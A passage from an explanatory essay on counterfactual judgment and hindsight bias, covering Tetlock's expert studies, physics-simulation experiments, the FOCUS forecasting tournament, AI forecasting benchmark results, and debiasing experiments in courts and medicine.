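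An expert can accept that the driver could have gone straight on and still reject the claim about him. The expert can say that Austria would have attacked Serbia even if the archduke had survived, or that his survival would only have postponed the war until the next crisis. Tetlock calls the second reply a second-order counterfactual, because it imagines a further event that leads to the same outcome. This reply is hard to refute, since an expert can always imagine another crisis, but it may be true. If each year had brought a 20% chance of a crisis that led to war, the chance of ten more years of peace would have been only about 11%. The wrong turn could then have determined when the war began while making little difference to whether it happened.

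Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found the same pattern. A covering law is a general rule meant to explain particular events, such as the rule that states balance against a dominant power. Experts strongly committed to such a law were more likely to reject claims that an outcome it explained could easily have been different. So were experts who disliked leaving questions open. These results are correlations, so they do not establish that experts held the theory before they judged the history. Someone might study the Cold War in detail, conclude that nuclear war was never close, and come to believe in deterrence as a result.

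Experts' theories did not fully determine which alternatives they accepted. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, also ran experiments in which they encouraged experts to think through particular "what if" scenarios, and many experts were surprised by how plausible the scenarios seemed.

### Forecasts that were "almost right"

Experts treated near misses quite differently when their own forecasts had failed, accepting those that protected the forecasts. In the second study of his 1998 paper, Tetlock went back to experts who had made conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if certain conditions hold. Some had predicted in the late 1980s that the Soviet Communist Party would still be in power five years later. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they could point out that hardliners had tried to seize power in August 1991 and argue that the coup had nearly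 succeeded. The experts who most wanted simple, settled explanations showed the effect most strongly, and they had also been the most inclined to reject near misses that threatened their theories.

The near-miss excuse is sometimes reasonable. In 1995 the people of Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who had predicted a vote for independence was wrong, but by much less than if 80% had voted against, and has less reason to abandon the analysis behind the prediction. By the same reasoning, someone who predicted that Quebec would stay in Canada was nearly wrong and should not treat the result as a triumph. The problem is that people may make this allowance only for themselves. Tetlock's two studies concerned different events, so they show opposite attitudes to near misses among experts in general, but they don't show that any one expert gave contradictory answers about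 the same event.

Some experts also misremembered their forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, Collins reports that many experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. The Israeli students made the same mistake about their predictions for Nixon's trips. An expert who believes the forecast was right sees no failure to explain and no need to claim a near miss.

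### When did peace over Cuba become inevitable?

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the superpowers seemed close to war. Tetlock and Lebow used the crisis to test whether experts' beliefs about what happened were consistent with their beliefs about what could have happened instead.

They asked experts two questions. For the first, the experts took it as certain that the crisis had ended peacefully by 29 October, when the two leaders had reached an agreement. They then worked backwards to 16 October, drawing a graph of how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day. The graph showed when each expert thought peace had become inevitable. The second question was about all the endings more violent than the actual one, which had become impossible by 29 October. The experts drew a second graph of how likely those endings had been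 on each earlier day.

The second graph should have contained no new information. The crisis was going to end either peacefully or more violently, so the two probabilities for any day had to add up to 100%. An expert who thought peace was 70% likely on 20 October should have put the chance of violence at 30%. But asking when peace became inevitable prompts people to look for causes of what happened, such as Kennedy's caution, while asking when violence became impossible prompts them to look for ways things could have gone wrong, such as a nervous submarine captain.

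Some experts judged the violent endings as a single group. Others first divided them according to whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread, whether it caused more than 100 casualties and, if it did, whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They then judged each of the six resulting categories separately. The six probabilities added up to more than the probability experts gave to violence as a whole.

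Suppose an expert thinks that peace was 70% likely on a certain day, and then gives these invented figures for the violent endings:

| How the crisis might have ended | Fighting stays in the Caribbean | Fighting spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 casualties | 15% | 4% |
| Over 100 casualties, no nuclear weapons | 12% | 8% |
| Over 100 casualties, nuclear weapons used | 5% | 6% |

The violent endings add up to 50%, so the total with peace is 120%. None of the six figures looks unreasonable alone, so the excess becomes apparent only when someone adds them up.

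Psychologists had already found this effect in other judgments. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that students estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. People judge the description of an event, and a more detailed description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked and makes each possibility easier to imagine. But dividing an outcome into parts can't make it more likely, and every detail added to a particular story makes that story less likely.

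Detailed alternatives may therefore correct one error and cause another. The true share of deaths due to natural causes was far above both of the students' figures, so the more detailed question brought them closer to the truth. For the missile crisis, nobody knows the right answer. An expert whose figures total 120% has made a mistake, but we can't tell whether 70% was too high for peace or 50% was too high for violence. Dividing both figures by 1.2 would give 58% for peace and 42% for violence, but this assumes that the expert exaggerated both in the same proportion.

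Tetlock and Lebow therefore saw a danger in being open to alternatives as well as in ignoring them, because the more effort experts put into exploring imagined worlds, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them. In his 2005 book, Tetlock found that this risk was greatest for the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, were less affected because they took the alternatives less seriously. Foxes' openness makes them better at admitting that history could have gone differently, but also easier to mislead with a detailed story. This complicates efforts to reduce hindsight bias by having people list alternatives.

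### Democrats, Republicans and the disasters that never happened

Epstude, Effron and Roese (2022) studied ordinary voters rather than experts like Tetlock's. *Polarized imagination* reports four studies with 1,186 Democrats and Republicans. People usually imagine how things could have gone better, but these partisans were more likely to think of alternatives, and to agree with them, in whichever direction suited their politics. According to *Thinking about possibilities*, the introduction to the journal issue containing the research, one topic was what would have happened if Trump or Biden had not passed controversial tax cuts. A supporter of the president would be expected to imagine a worse economy without the cuts, and an opponent a better one.

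Such beliefs can affect moral judgments. Effron, Epstude and Roese (2024), in *Motivated counterfactual thinking and moral inconsistency*, argue that people imagine whatever alternative justifies the verdict they prefer. For example, Republicans and Democrats can disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic would have gone if Trump had won the 2020 election, and the actual death count from 2021 cannot settle the disagreement. People can also imagine alternatives that justify a favorable view of themselves. In research the paper describes, white students who expected to look racist exaggerated how much worse they could have behaved in the past.

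Daniel Effron, a psychologist at London Business School, had earlier found that an imagined alternative can help to excuse a lie. *It Could Have Been True* (2018) reported three studies with 2,783 Americans, who judged political claims they knew to be false, such as the claim that more people had attended Trump's inauguration than Obama's. Some participants first considered how the claim could have been true, for example if the weather had been nicer. This made telling the falsehood seem less unethical to participants whose politics it suited. The effect was smaller and less reliable among other participants, partly because they doubted that the alternative was plausible.

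The last of the four studies in *Polarized imagination* looked at blame for disasters that nearly happened. People generally blame someone more for a bad event that came close to happening, and the effect was stronger when they opposed the leader. Later work by most of the same researchers supports this. In *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?*, Roese, Mackin and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,927 Americans. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026) describes the procedure. Roughly equal numbers of Trump and Biden supporters read about six disasters that never happened, including a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States and the death of a third of the population from Covid-19. They read that these disasters either had or had not come close to happening, and wrote down a reason. Then they rated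 how much each president was to blame.

People thought the disasters had come closer to happening under the president they opposed, and blamed him more. The gap in blame was wider among those who had read that the disasters were close. All three researchers who wrote the 2022 paper also worked on these experiments, so the experiments confirm its result but don't independently replicate it. The wording may also have encouraged blame, since the researchers asked in one question how much a president deserved for "nearly allowing" a nuclear strike, which presupposes that he nearly did.

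Even so, a strong partisan difference does not prove bias. Someone with good reason to think a president reckless also has good reason to think that war came closer while he was in office. The results for praise make this less convincing as a full explanation. If people were only applying their views of each president's competence, they should also have given their own president more credit for preventing disasters, and Kellogg Insight reports that they did not. But this result doesn't rule the explanation out, because people may think that preventing a nuclear attack is simply a president's job and deserves no special praise.

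### When it is reasonable to rely on a theory

Tetlock's experts can make the same defence. To judge what would have happened in Cuba if bad weather had hidden the missiles for another month, an expert has to rely on general knowledge of how leaders behave, and would be wrong to ignore a well-supported theory just because it is their own.

Suppose a month's delay would have carried a 1% chance of nuclear war if deterrence works as its supporters think, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. An expert who is 90% sure that deterrence works should put the chance of war at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and one who is only 30% sure should put it at 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%. Their answers differ by a factor of almost five, but both follow correctly from what they believe. We would therefore expect the correlation Tetlock found between experts' theories and the alternatives they accepted if all the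 experts were reasoning well.

The strength of this defence depends on how well supported the theory is, and there are few independent historical cases to test it against. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 0.1% if deterrence works and 2% if it doesn't, forty years of peace would be 96% likely in the first case and 45% likely in the second. After those forty years, someone who started out undecided should be only about 68% confident that deterrence works, well short of 90%.

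Near misses are additional evidence, because a theory that makes war very unlikely also makes several near misses surprising. An expert can fairly use the theory to doubt a reported near miss. But the expert can't then count the lack of near misses as further support, since the theory was the reason for dismissing them. Doing so counts the same evidence twice, and it would let the expert keep a mistaken theory almost regardless of what happened.

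Tetlock measured whether experts hold on to their theories too firmly. Before an outcome was known, he asked them how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view was correct. From these answers and the experts' confidence in their own view, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much they should change their minds once the outcome is known.

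For example, an expert might be 80% confident in a theory that gives a government a 10% chance of collapsing, while a rival theory gives it 60%. If the government collapses, the expert's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 10%) ÷ (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%) = 40%. Collins reports that when results surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the change that the formula required and hedgehogs only 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up 56% confident and a typical hedgehog 72%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

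This is much stronger evidence of bias than a disagreement about Cuba, because the experts fell short of a standard they had set themselves. Some may have given hasty probabilities and had good reason to revise them later. That would explain some errors, but it is less clear why honest revisions should so regularly favour the theory that had just failed. However, the test applies to forecasts, and an expert who is stubborn about a failed forecast might still judge an alternative past fairly.

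Researchers can also detect bias by varying what the evidence supports and seeing whether people hold it to the same standard. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock asked experts to imagine that historians had found new documents in the Kremlin's archives. The documents either supported or contradicted the experts' views about how Soviet history could have gone. Experts were more critical of the historians' methods when they disliked the findings. Some extra suspicion of a surprising result is justified, since a document that contradicts much other evidence is more likely to be a forgery or a mistake. But what the documents said doesn't change whether the historians checked that they were genuine, so an expert who knows how the historians worked should give the same answer to that question in either case.

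## Forecasting contests in simulated worlds that can be run again

In a computer simulation, researchers can change one thing, run it again and see what would have happened. They can then check people's answers to counterfactual questions against the truth, which nobody could do for the hospital deaths or the Cuban missile crisis.

The simplest simulations contain little more than colliding balls. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) showed people clips in which ball A hit ball B and asked whether B would have gone through a gate if A had not been there. In one experiment, 82 people rated 18 clips on a scale from 0 ("definitely no") to 100 ("definitely yes"). After each answer, they watched the clip again without ball A, so they learned whether they had been right.

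Some clips formed pairs in which the balls moved identically but the right answers differed. In one pair, a brick blocked the path B would have taken without A in one clip and stood elsewhere in the other. In another pair, B would have reached the gate through a teleporter only if the teleporter was on. People easily took the bricks and teleporters into account.

### Imagining the ball's path, with errors

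Gerstenberg and his co-authors explain the answers with a model in which people picture the scene without ball A and imprecisely follow B to see where it ends up. A computer simulates this by removing A and nudging B's direction by a small random angle at every step after the moment when the balls would have collided. The model's prediction of people's average rating is the share of 1,000 runs in which B goes through the gate. In one clip, B went through in 572 runs, so the prediction was 57 out of 100. If B had been heading for the middle of the gate, the nudges would rarely have made it miss, and the prediction would have been close to 100.

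The researchers chose the size of nudge that best fitted the ratings, which was typically 0.9 degrees. In a second experiment, 80 people watched 32 clips with three balls, and the best size was 2 degrees, probably because people now had to imagine new collisions as well as a single path. With no nudges at all, the model gives the true answer for each clip, either 0 or 100, so comparing it with the ratings measures people's accuracy:

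| | Two balls | Three balls |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings and noisy model | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Typical gap between ratings and noisy model | 13 points | 20 points |
| Correlation between ratings and true answers | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Typical gap between ratings and true answers | 28 points | 30 points |

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The gaps in the table are root-mean-square averages, so squaring them gives Brier scores of about 0.08 for two balls and 0.09 for three. People's average ratings were much better than guesses. A typical individual would have scored worse, because averaging cancels some errors. On the other hand, many of the clips were deliberately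 close, and a rating near 50 is sensible when the ball would only just have gone in.

Some of the errors were systematic, so averaging more people's answers would not remove them. In one clip with three balls, people thought the target ball would probably have gone through the gate if one of the others had been absent, although the third ball would have been in its way. In another, either of two balls could have knocked the target in without the other, but people were less sure about the one that approached at an angle.

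Eye movements also suggest that people run something like a simulation. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment that tracked where people looked before balls A and B collided. When people had to judge what would have happened without ball A, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken. When they only had to judge where B actually went, the share was 8%.

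### When there is too much to simulate

In *Causal judgments in complex situations*, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg asked 50 people about 20 clips with between 2 and 12 balls. As the number of balls rose, people's answers increasingly departed from what the simulation showed would have happened. Their average certainty also fell, from 90 with two balls to 62 with twelve, on a scale from 0 for an answer in the middle of the slider to 100 for an answer at either end.

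A separate group judged whether ball A had influenced how B went through the gate, either by hitting it or through a chain of other balls. In the most crowded clips, the two groups' ratings were almost perfectly correlated, although the correct answers to the two questions were not. People seem to have replaced the hard question of whether B would have missed without A with the easier one of whether A had affected it. This is usually a fair shortcut, since the correct answers correlated at about 0.69 across many randomly generated clips, but Lu and colleagues deliberately chose clips in which the two answers differed. The pattern is tentative because they used only four clips for each number of balls.

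If hospital reviewers took the same shortcut, they would assume that whenever an error contributed to a death, the patient would have lived without it. They would be wrong about patients who were too ill to survive anyway.

People can also judge well how a person's other choice would have turned out, if they see enough of what happened. In Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *That was close! A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments about decisions*, a player had ten steps to reach a star by a red path or a blue one, and doors on the paths opened and closed at random. Fifty people judged beforehand whether the player would win on a particular path, and when there were doors they mostly answered near the middle of the scale. Another 50 watched the whole attempt and then judged whether the player would have won on the other path. They were much more confident, and their average answers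 correlated at 0.94 with the predictions of a model that used the doors' actual movements.

In three of these games, the player chose the red path and lost because its door never opened. The blue door also stayed shut in the first game, but opened just in time in the second and very early in the third. People thought the player would have lost on the blue path in the first game and probably won in the other two. The player lost the same way each time, but people's answers differed because they could see whether and when the blue door opened. Historians and hospital reviewers can rarely observe what would have happened under a different choice.

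### The Inca without a river

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, wanted to study questions closer to those intelligence analysts face. After an intelligence failure, analysts often conclude that another method would have prevented it, and that conclusion becomes a lesson. According to IARPA's programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on whether such judgments were accurate. The programme tested them by having hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

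Quartz described the first round, which finished before the Covid-19 pandemic. It used four simulations: the strategy game Civilization V; CritterWorld, a world of spreading species; ReconBlindChess, a form of chess; and PurplePox, an epidemic. Teams studied one run of a simulation and then estimated what would have happened if something had been different.

In Civilization V, players found cities, develop technology and fight wars. For FOCUS, the computer played all six civilizations. In one game, the Inca became the leading power around turn 400 and were far ahead of the others by turn 500. Forecasters received a 57-page report on the game and had to consider whether the Inca would still have become the most powerful civilization if the river around their capital had dried up at the start.

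Two members of the winning team, neither of whom had played the game before, began in different ways. Before reading the report, Ezra Karger, an economics student, worked out how often a civilization's population at turn 150 fell into each of the ranges that the forecasters had to choose between. He had 300 examples from the 50 practice games his team could run. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, first reduced the report to about 200 words. Both then researched the river by reading players' forums and questioning teammates who knew the game. They considered whether losing the river might help the Inca, because rivals might leave a weaker neighbour alone and attack bigger threats.

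Karger's method protects against the simulation heuristic because it compares the Inca's rise, a vivid story with one ending, with 300 other examples, including many civilizations that started well and then collapsed.

### Who did best

Rich and Karger were two of 30 superforecasters, people who had scored in the top 2% in earlier tournaments on world events. Over a year, they answered 100 questions across the four simulations. The control group were students training to be intelligence analysts, with no extra instruction in counterfactual questions. The superforecasters' team scored 0.6 standard deviations above the control group. A team of trained volunteers from the public, run by the research company Raytheon BBN, scored 0.37 above it. A team run by another company, Charles River Analytics, did about as well as the control group.

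These scores rank the teams but don't show how often any of them was right, so the winners may have been good at the task or just less bad than the others. It is also unclear how much of the Raytheon team's lead came from its training. The volunteers followed an eight-step procedure that alternated between working alone and comparing notes, but Raytheon had first selected them with intelligence and personality tests. *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* (McDermott, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes the Charles River researchers' different approach, a five-stage process meant to increase the number and quality of the explanations that analysts consider.

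PurplePox was the hardest simulation. The forecasters had data for one county of an imaginary island and had to estimate how the disease would have spread across the whole island if schools had closed early. Small errors in estimating the effect of closing schools grow quickly in an epidemic. If each case causes 1.5 new ones, a single case leads to about 3,300 in the twentieth round of infection, but if each causes 1.4, it leads to only about 840.

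Epidemiologists volunteered to advise the superforecasters, who said the advice helped a lot and then forecast the epidemic more accurately than any other team. The researchers then asked the epidemiologists for their own estimates. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the project, told Quartz that these were "way off", even though the experts knew the type of model the simulation was based on.

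This is only an anecdote, since Quartz does not report the experts' scores or how many experts there were. The superforecasters had also practised on many other questions and discussed their estimates as a team. Still, it fits Tetlock's finding that, among experts on world politics, knowing a subject did not guarantee good judgment about it. The psychologist Don Moore, who was not involved in FOCUS, doubted that the superforecasters' skills would carry over to every other field.

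### Which rerun counts as the right answer

The FOCUS researchers simulated the epidemic many times with schools open and many times with schools closed, and compared the averages. That comparison shows the average effect of closing schools. A counterfactual question is about what closing them would have done in the particular run that the forecasters saw, which can be different if that run was unusual.

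In Pearl's coin game, for example, the winner would have lost with the other guess, but that guess would win half the time if someone replayed the game with a new toss. The clips with balls avoid this problem because nothing in them is random, so a single rerun without ball A shows what would have happened.

Quartz does not explain how far the FOCUS reruns kept the random events of the original run. If the reruns used new random events, forecasters who correctly used what the report revealed about luck could have lost points. That would be like scoring answers about the man who died after surgery against the 50% survival rate of new patients, when the correct answer for him was 30%. Whether the random events are kept matters less when the supposed change comes at the very start, because almost everything that follows may turn out differently anyway.

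### Several estimates from each person

Quartz reported that nobody had yet published research on the results of the first round. In 2021, the Raytheon team's researchers reported on a later competition, in which all the simulations except CritterWorld were new. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues studied teams of three people who each spent 12 hours on 18 questions. Everyone studied the background, listed at least five causes of the outcome and made a forecast. They then discussed their disagreements with their teammates and revised their forecasts.

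The teams' answers were more accurate when the researchers averaged in the earlier forecasts along with the revised ones. The researchers compared ten ways of combining answers with a plain average, and this one reduced the error score most, by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had followed the procedure closely reduced it by 0.0052, and weighting by scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning reduced it by 0.0023.

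These gains are very small. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives 70% to something that happens has a Brier score of 0.09. To improve that score by 0.0066, the forecaster would have to say about 71% instead. Widmer and colleagues give no margins of error, so the order of the methods could be partly due to chance.

Giving more weight to the people in whom teammates had most confidence made the answers slightly worse, by 0.0034. Mellers had found something similar with trivia questions, where discussion made groups less accurate if the most confident members knew the least. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcomes also made the answers worse, by 0.0019. If this second result is not due to chance, people's accuracy about what happened is a poor guide to their accuracy about what would have happened.

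As with panels of hospital reviewers, averaging a person's two estimates would not remove a bias that affected both, such as one caused by knowing the actual outcome.

IARPA says FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn lessons from the past, but its summary of the programme gives no figures to support this.

### Forecasts after a change

Karger, by then at the Forecasting Research Institute, later helped build a similar test for AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict outcomes such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. The computer then continues the game, and the researchers score the predictions.

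Most of the questions are ordinary forecasts, and they are hard. Nine AI models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 on yes-or-no questions, so the best did only a little better than always saying 50%, and the worst did clearly worse. These models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the leading ones. The nine models had little trouble reading the reports, since they answered questions about the state of the game at turn 60 almost perfectly.

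Lee and colleagues can also copy the saved game, change something and let the game continue. In two small trials, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Each model made one forecast without knowing about the change and another after learning of it, and the researchers scored both against what happened in the altered game. Learning of the change improved every model's average score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The models therefore tended to adjust their forecasts in the right direction, though this doesn't show that they judged the size of the effect well.

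The paper also reports Brier scores for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models. It scored 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. This rise is harder to interpret because the paper does not specify whether the forecasts were scored against the altered game or the original. If it was the original, the rise shows only that the model changed its forecasts, as it should have. If it was the altered game, learning of the change made the model much less accurate, which did not happen with the nine models.

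The researchers also gave 24 questions to ten people, who divided their probability between five ranges for the number of cities, the number of technologies or the size of a treasury. The error score, where lower is again better, was 0.171 for the average person and 0.154 for the group's combined forecasts. Spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges, which requires no knowledge of the game, would have scored 0.152, slightly better than either. With so few people and only two game worlds, the pilot mostly shows that the task can be run with human forecasters. It tested ordinary forecasting and did not measure how well people judge the effect of a change.

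Even the questions about changes are not fully counterfactual. The forecasters learn what the change is at turn 60 and predict what will follow without seeing how the original game continued, so its outcome can neither bias their predictions nor inform them.

### The comparison that is missing

In FOCUS, by contrast, everyone who worked on the Inca question knew how the original game had ended. To isolate the effect of outcome knowledge, researchers need to ask the same counterfactual question of people who know the outcome and people who don't, with no other difference between the two groups. None of these studies did that. In Lu's clips, ball B always went through the gate, so the actual outcome never varied. In Wu's game, the people who answered afterwards had seen the doors move as well as the result, and seeing the doors move could by itself explain their greater confidence.

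The two-ball experiment comes closest, almost by accident. The clips for the counterfactual question stopped shortly after the collision, before showing where B ended up. But about half the participants had already watched every clip to the end for another task. If knowing the endings had swayed them, they should have answered differently from the other participants. Gerstenberg and his co-authors found no sign that the order of the tasks mattered. This is weak evidence, because people may not have remembered the endings of 18 similar clips, and those who had not seen an ending could often have guessed it from where B was heading.

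A proper test would also have to allow for the fact that the outcome is evidence. Suppose researchers run 1,000 games and then rerun each one without the river, keeping everything else the same, including the random events as far as possible. These are invented results:

| In the original game | Games | Inca also win without the river | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inca won | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Inca lost | 400 | 40 | 10% |
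| All | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |

People who don't know how a game ended should say 46% on average, and people who know that the Inca won should say 70%. If the second group says 85%, 24 of the 39 points above the first group's correct answer are justified and 15 are bias. Fischhoff's students were supposed to ignore the ending, so any effect it had on their answers counted as an error. Here, researchers need the reruns to tell how much of the effect is an error. The same design could test people who grade an AI system's answers.

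## Attempts to remove the bias in courts, clinics and laboratories

Researchers have mainly tried to reduce hindsight bias by warning people about it, having them explain how things could have turned out otherwise, hiding the outcome from them, or recording their estimates before revealing it. Participants in these experiments mostly judge how likely an event was or whether someone was careless, so applying the remedies to counterfactual questions requires extrapolation. Hiding the outcome works well for judging carelessness but can make answers to counterfactual questions worse.

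### A judge's warning in a flood trial

A court deciding whether a defendant was negligent has to judge what the defendant should have known before the accident. Under a rule from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant who skipped a precaution was negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. That probability is hard to estimate because everyone in the courtroom knows that the harm happened.

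Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around this rule with 76 Stanford students. Each student spent about half an hour on a slide show, with a soundtrack, about Duluth, which had built a drawbridge over a river. Ships did not use the river in winter, but ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. Keeping an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge in time would cost the city $100,000 a year. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

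One group heard a planning committee discuss whether to hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence in a trial, after the city had decided against it and a barge had lodged under the bridge, flooding a bakery. A third group heard the trial too, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently, and the defence lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood.

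| Group | Students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 25 | 24.0% |
| After the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| After the flood, with extra instructions | 25 | 56.0% |

Most students who knew about the flood therefore condemned a decision that three-quarters of the planning group would have made. The evidence gave them little reason to condemn it. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years. If a flood needed both high water and something stuck under the bridge, its yearly chance based on that record was 8% or less. Adding the year of the flood makes it 6 years in 61, or 9.8%, still below the threshold. Students could reasonably have distrusted old records for a new bridge, but they had to judge by what the city knew when it made its decision.

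The extra instructions made almost no difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 29 percentage points to a rise of about 25. Other evidence makes a useful effect less likely. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier experiments in which warning people about the bias, urging them to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers all failed. Fischhoff's instruction to ignore the outcome had also done little.

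Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that some students may have missed the instructions or not acted on them. The judge asked them to think of alternatives, but nobody checked that they had thought of any. The more successful experiments required people to produce their reasons.

### Giving reasons for another outcome

Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the result of a scientific study how they would have explained the opposite result. This reduced hindsight bias without eliminating it. In their replication, Chen's team tested for the bias but not this remedy.

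In *Eliminating the hindsight bias* (1988), Arkes, Faust and colleagues tried a similar method on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and gave probabilities for three possible diagnoses. Some first learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct, then had to estimate the probabilities they would have given without knowing it. Those in this group who also had to write down one reason for each diagnosis were less likely to show the bias. The task was short and made them find support for diagnoses they believed were wrong.

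The alternative people explain need not be the opposite of what happened. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, proposed that explaining any plausible alternative leads people to think of others, and tested this in three experiments. That would be useful for events with many possible endings. Someone who knows that the British beat the Gurkhas could explain how the war might have ended in stalemate, and then find it easier to take a Gurkha victory seriously too.

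In *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review of medical training, Motavalli and Nestel (2016) distinguish explaining how the same events could have led to a different outcome from explaining how different events could have led to the same outcome. For the patient who died after surgery, explaining how he might have survived the operation helps a reviewer see that the death was not inevitable when the surgeon chose to operate. But to judge whether he would have lived without surgery, the reviewer also needs to consider how he might have died without it, for example because he was already too weak.

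Reviewers could therefore write one short reason why the supposed change would have altered the outcome and one why it would not. This adaptation is untested. The reasons are kept short because long, detailed stories about alternatives can seem more probable than they are, as they did to the experts on the Cuban missile crisis.

### Ten reasons or two

Listing many ways an event could have ended differently can leave people with more hindsight bias than listing a few. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found this using the Gurkha story. In its first experiment, with 56 students, those who did not know the ending gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning. Those who knew the ending and listed two ways the losing side could have won gave that side 45%, while those who had to list ten ways gave it 24%.

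The wording of the question differed slightly between people who knew the ending and people who did not, which makes those figures harder to compare. A second experiment, with 79 students, added a group who knew the ending but listed nothing. This time the students estimated the chance of the outcome they had read about:

| What students knew and did | Students | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the ending | 19 | 48.3% |
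| Knew the ending, listed nothing | 20 | 58.2% |
| Knew the ending, asked for two alternatives | 19 | 54.3% |
| Knew the ending, asked for ten alternatives | 21 | 68.0% |

Asking for ten alternatives raised the bias from about 10 points to 20. The students listed about nine on average and found this much harder than listing two. Sanna and colleagues think the difficulty made the alternatives seem unlikely. People who run out of good reasons may also resort to bad ones, such as one student's suggestion of assassinating the British commanders, and these may make the whole alternative look weak.

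The results of asking for two were less encouraging. The estimate was 4 points lower than with no list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was also not significantly higher than the estimate of students who did not know the ending, but groups of 19 are too small for this to be good evidence that the bias had gone.

Two papers from the same research group report more cases in which attempts to reduce the bias increased it. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives also thought the known outcome more likely, apparently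 because frowning made the task feel harder.

Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reports that Sanna left his post after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, presented evidence of "odd statistical patterns" in his work. A later report, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*, counts eight retracted papers. This is a reason to want an independent replication before relying on the 2002 data, though it does not show that anything was wrong with them.

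Researchers also disagree about the ease-of-retrieval effect, in which people judge by how easily examples come to mind. This effect is supposed to explain the backfire. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, which shrank by up to a third after they allowed for publication bias. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that this correction was too small and that publication bias could explain all the significant results. It adds that the only registered replication, by Groncki and colleagues, did not support the effect.

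Motavalli and Nestel still advise using at most two or three alternatives. This is sensible, since a short list takes less time and has some support from the neuropsychologists. But the backfire is not well established, and we can't assume that a third reason is safe and a fourth harmful.

### Keeping the outcome out of sight

Clinicopathologic conferences let hospitals collect doctors' judgments before the outcome can bias them, because the doctors discuss a difficult case before a speaker reveals the diagnosis. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988) compared doctors who made their judgments before the announcement with others who tried to say afterwards what they would have thought. In the first group, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, while 50% of the second group claimed that they would have. Less experienced doctors showed the bias consistently, but more experienced doctors showed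 it only on the easier cases. Hospitals could therefore judge how difficult a diagnosis was more accurately by collecting doctors' answers before the announcement.

*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise used to train Israeli intelligence officers. Cadets receive disguised versions of the reports available before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it, although Israelis commonly regard the surprise as a gross intelligence failure. Gordon heard this from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps and gives no figures. If the account is accurate, it suggests that the attack was harder to foresee than it looks now. The exercise doesn't show what would have happened if the army had mobilised earlier.

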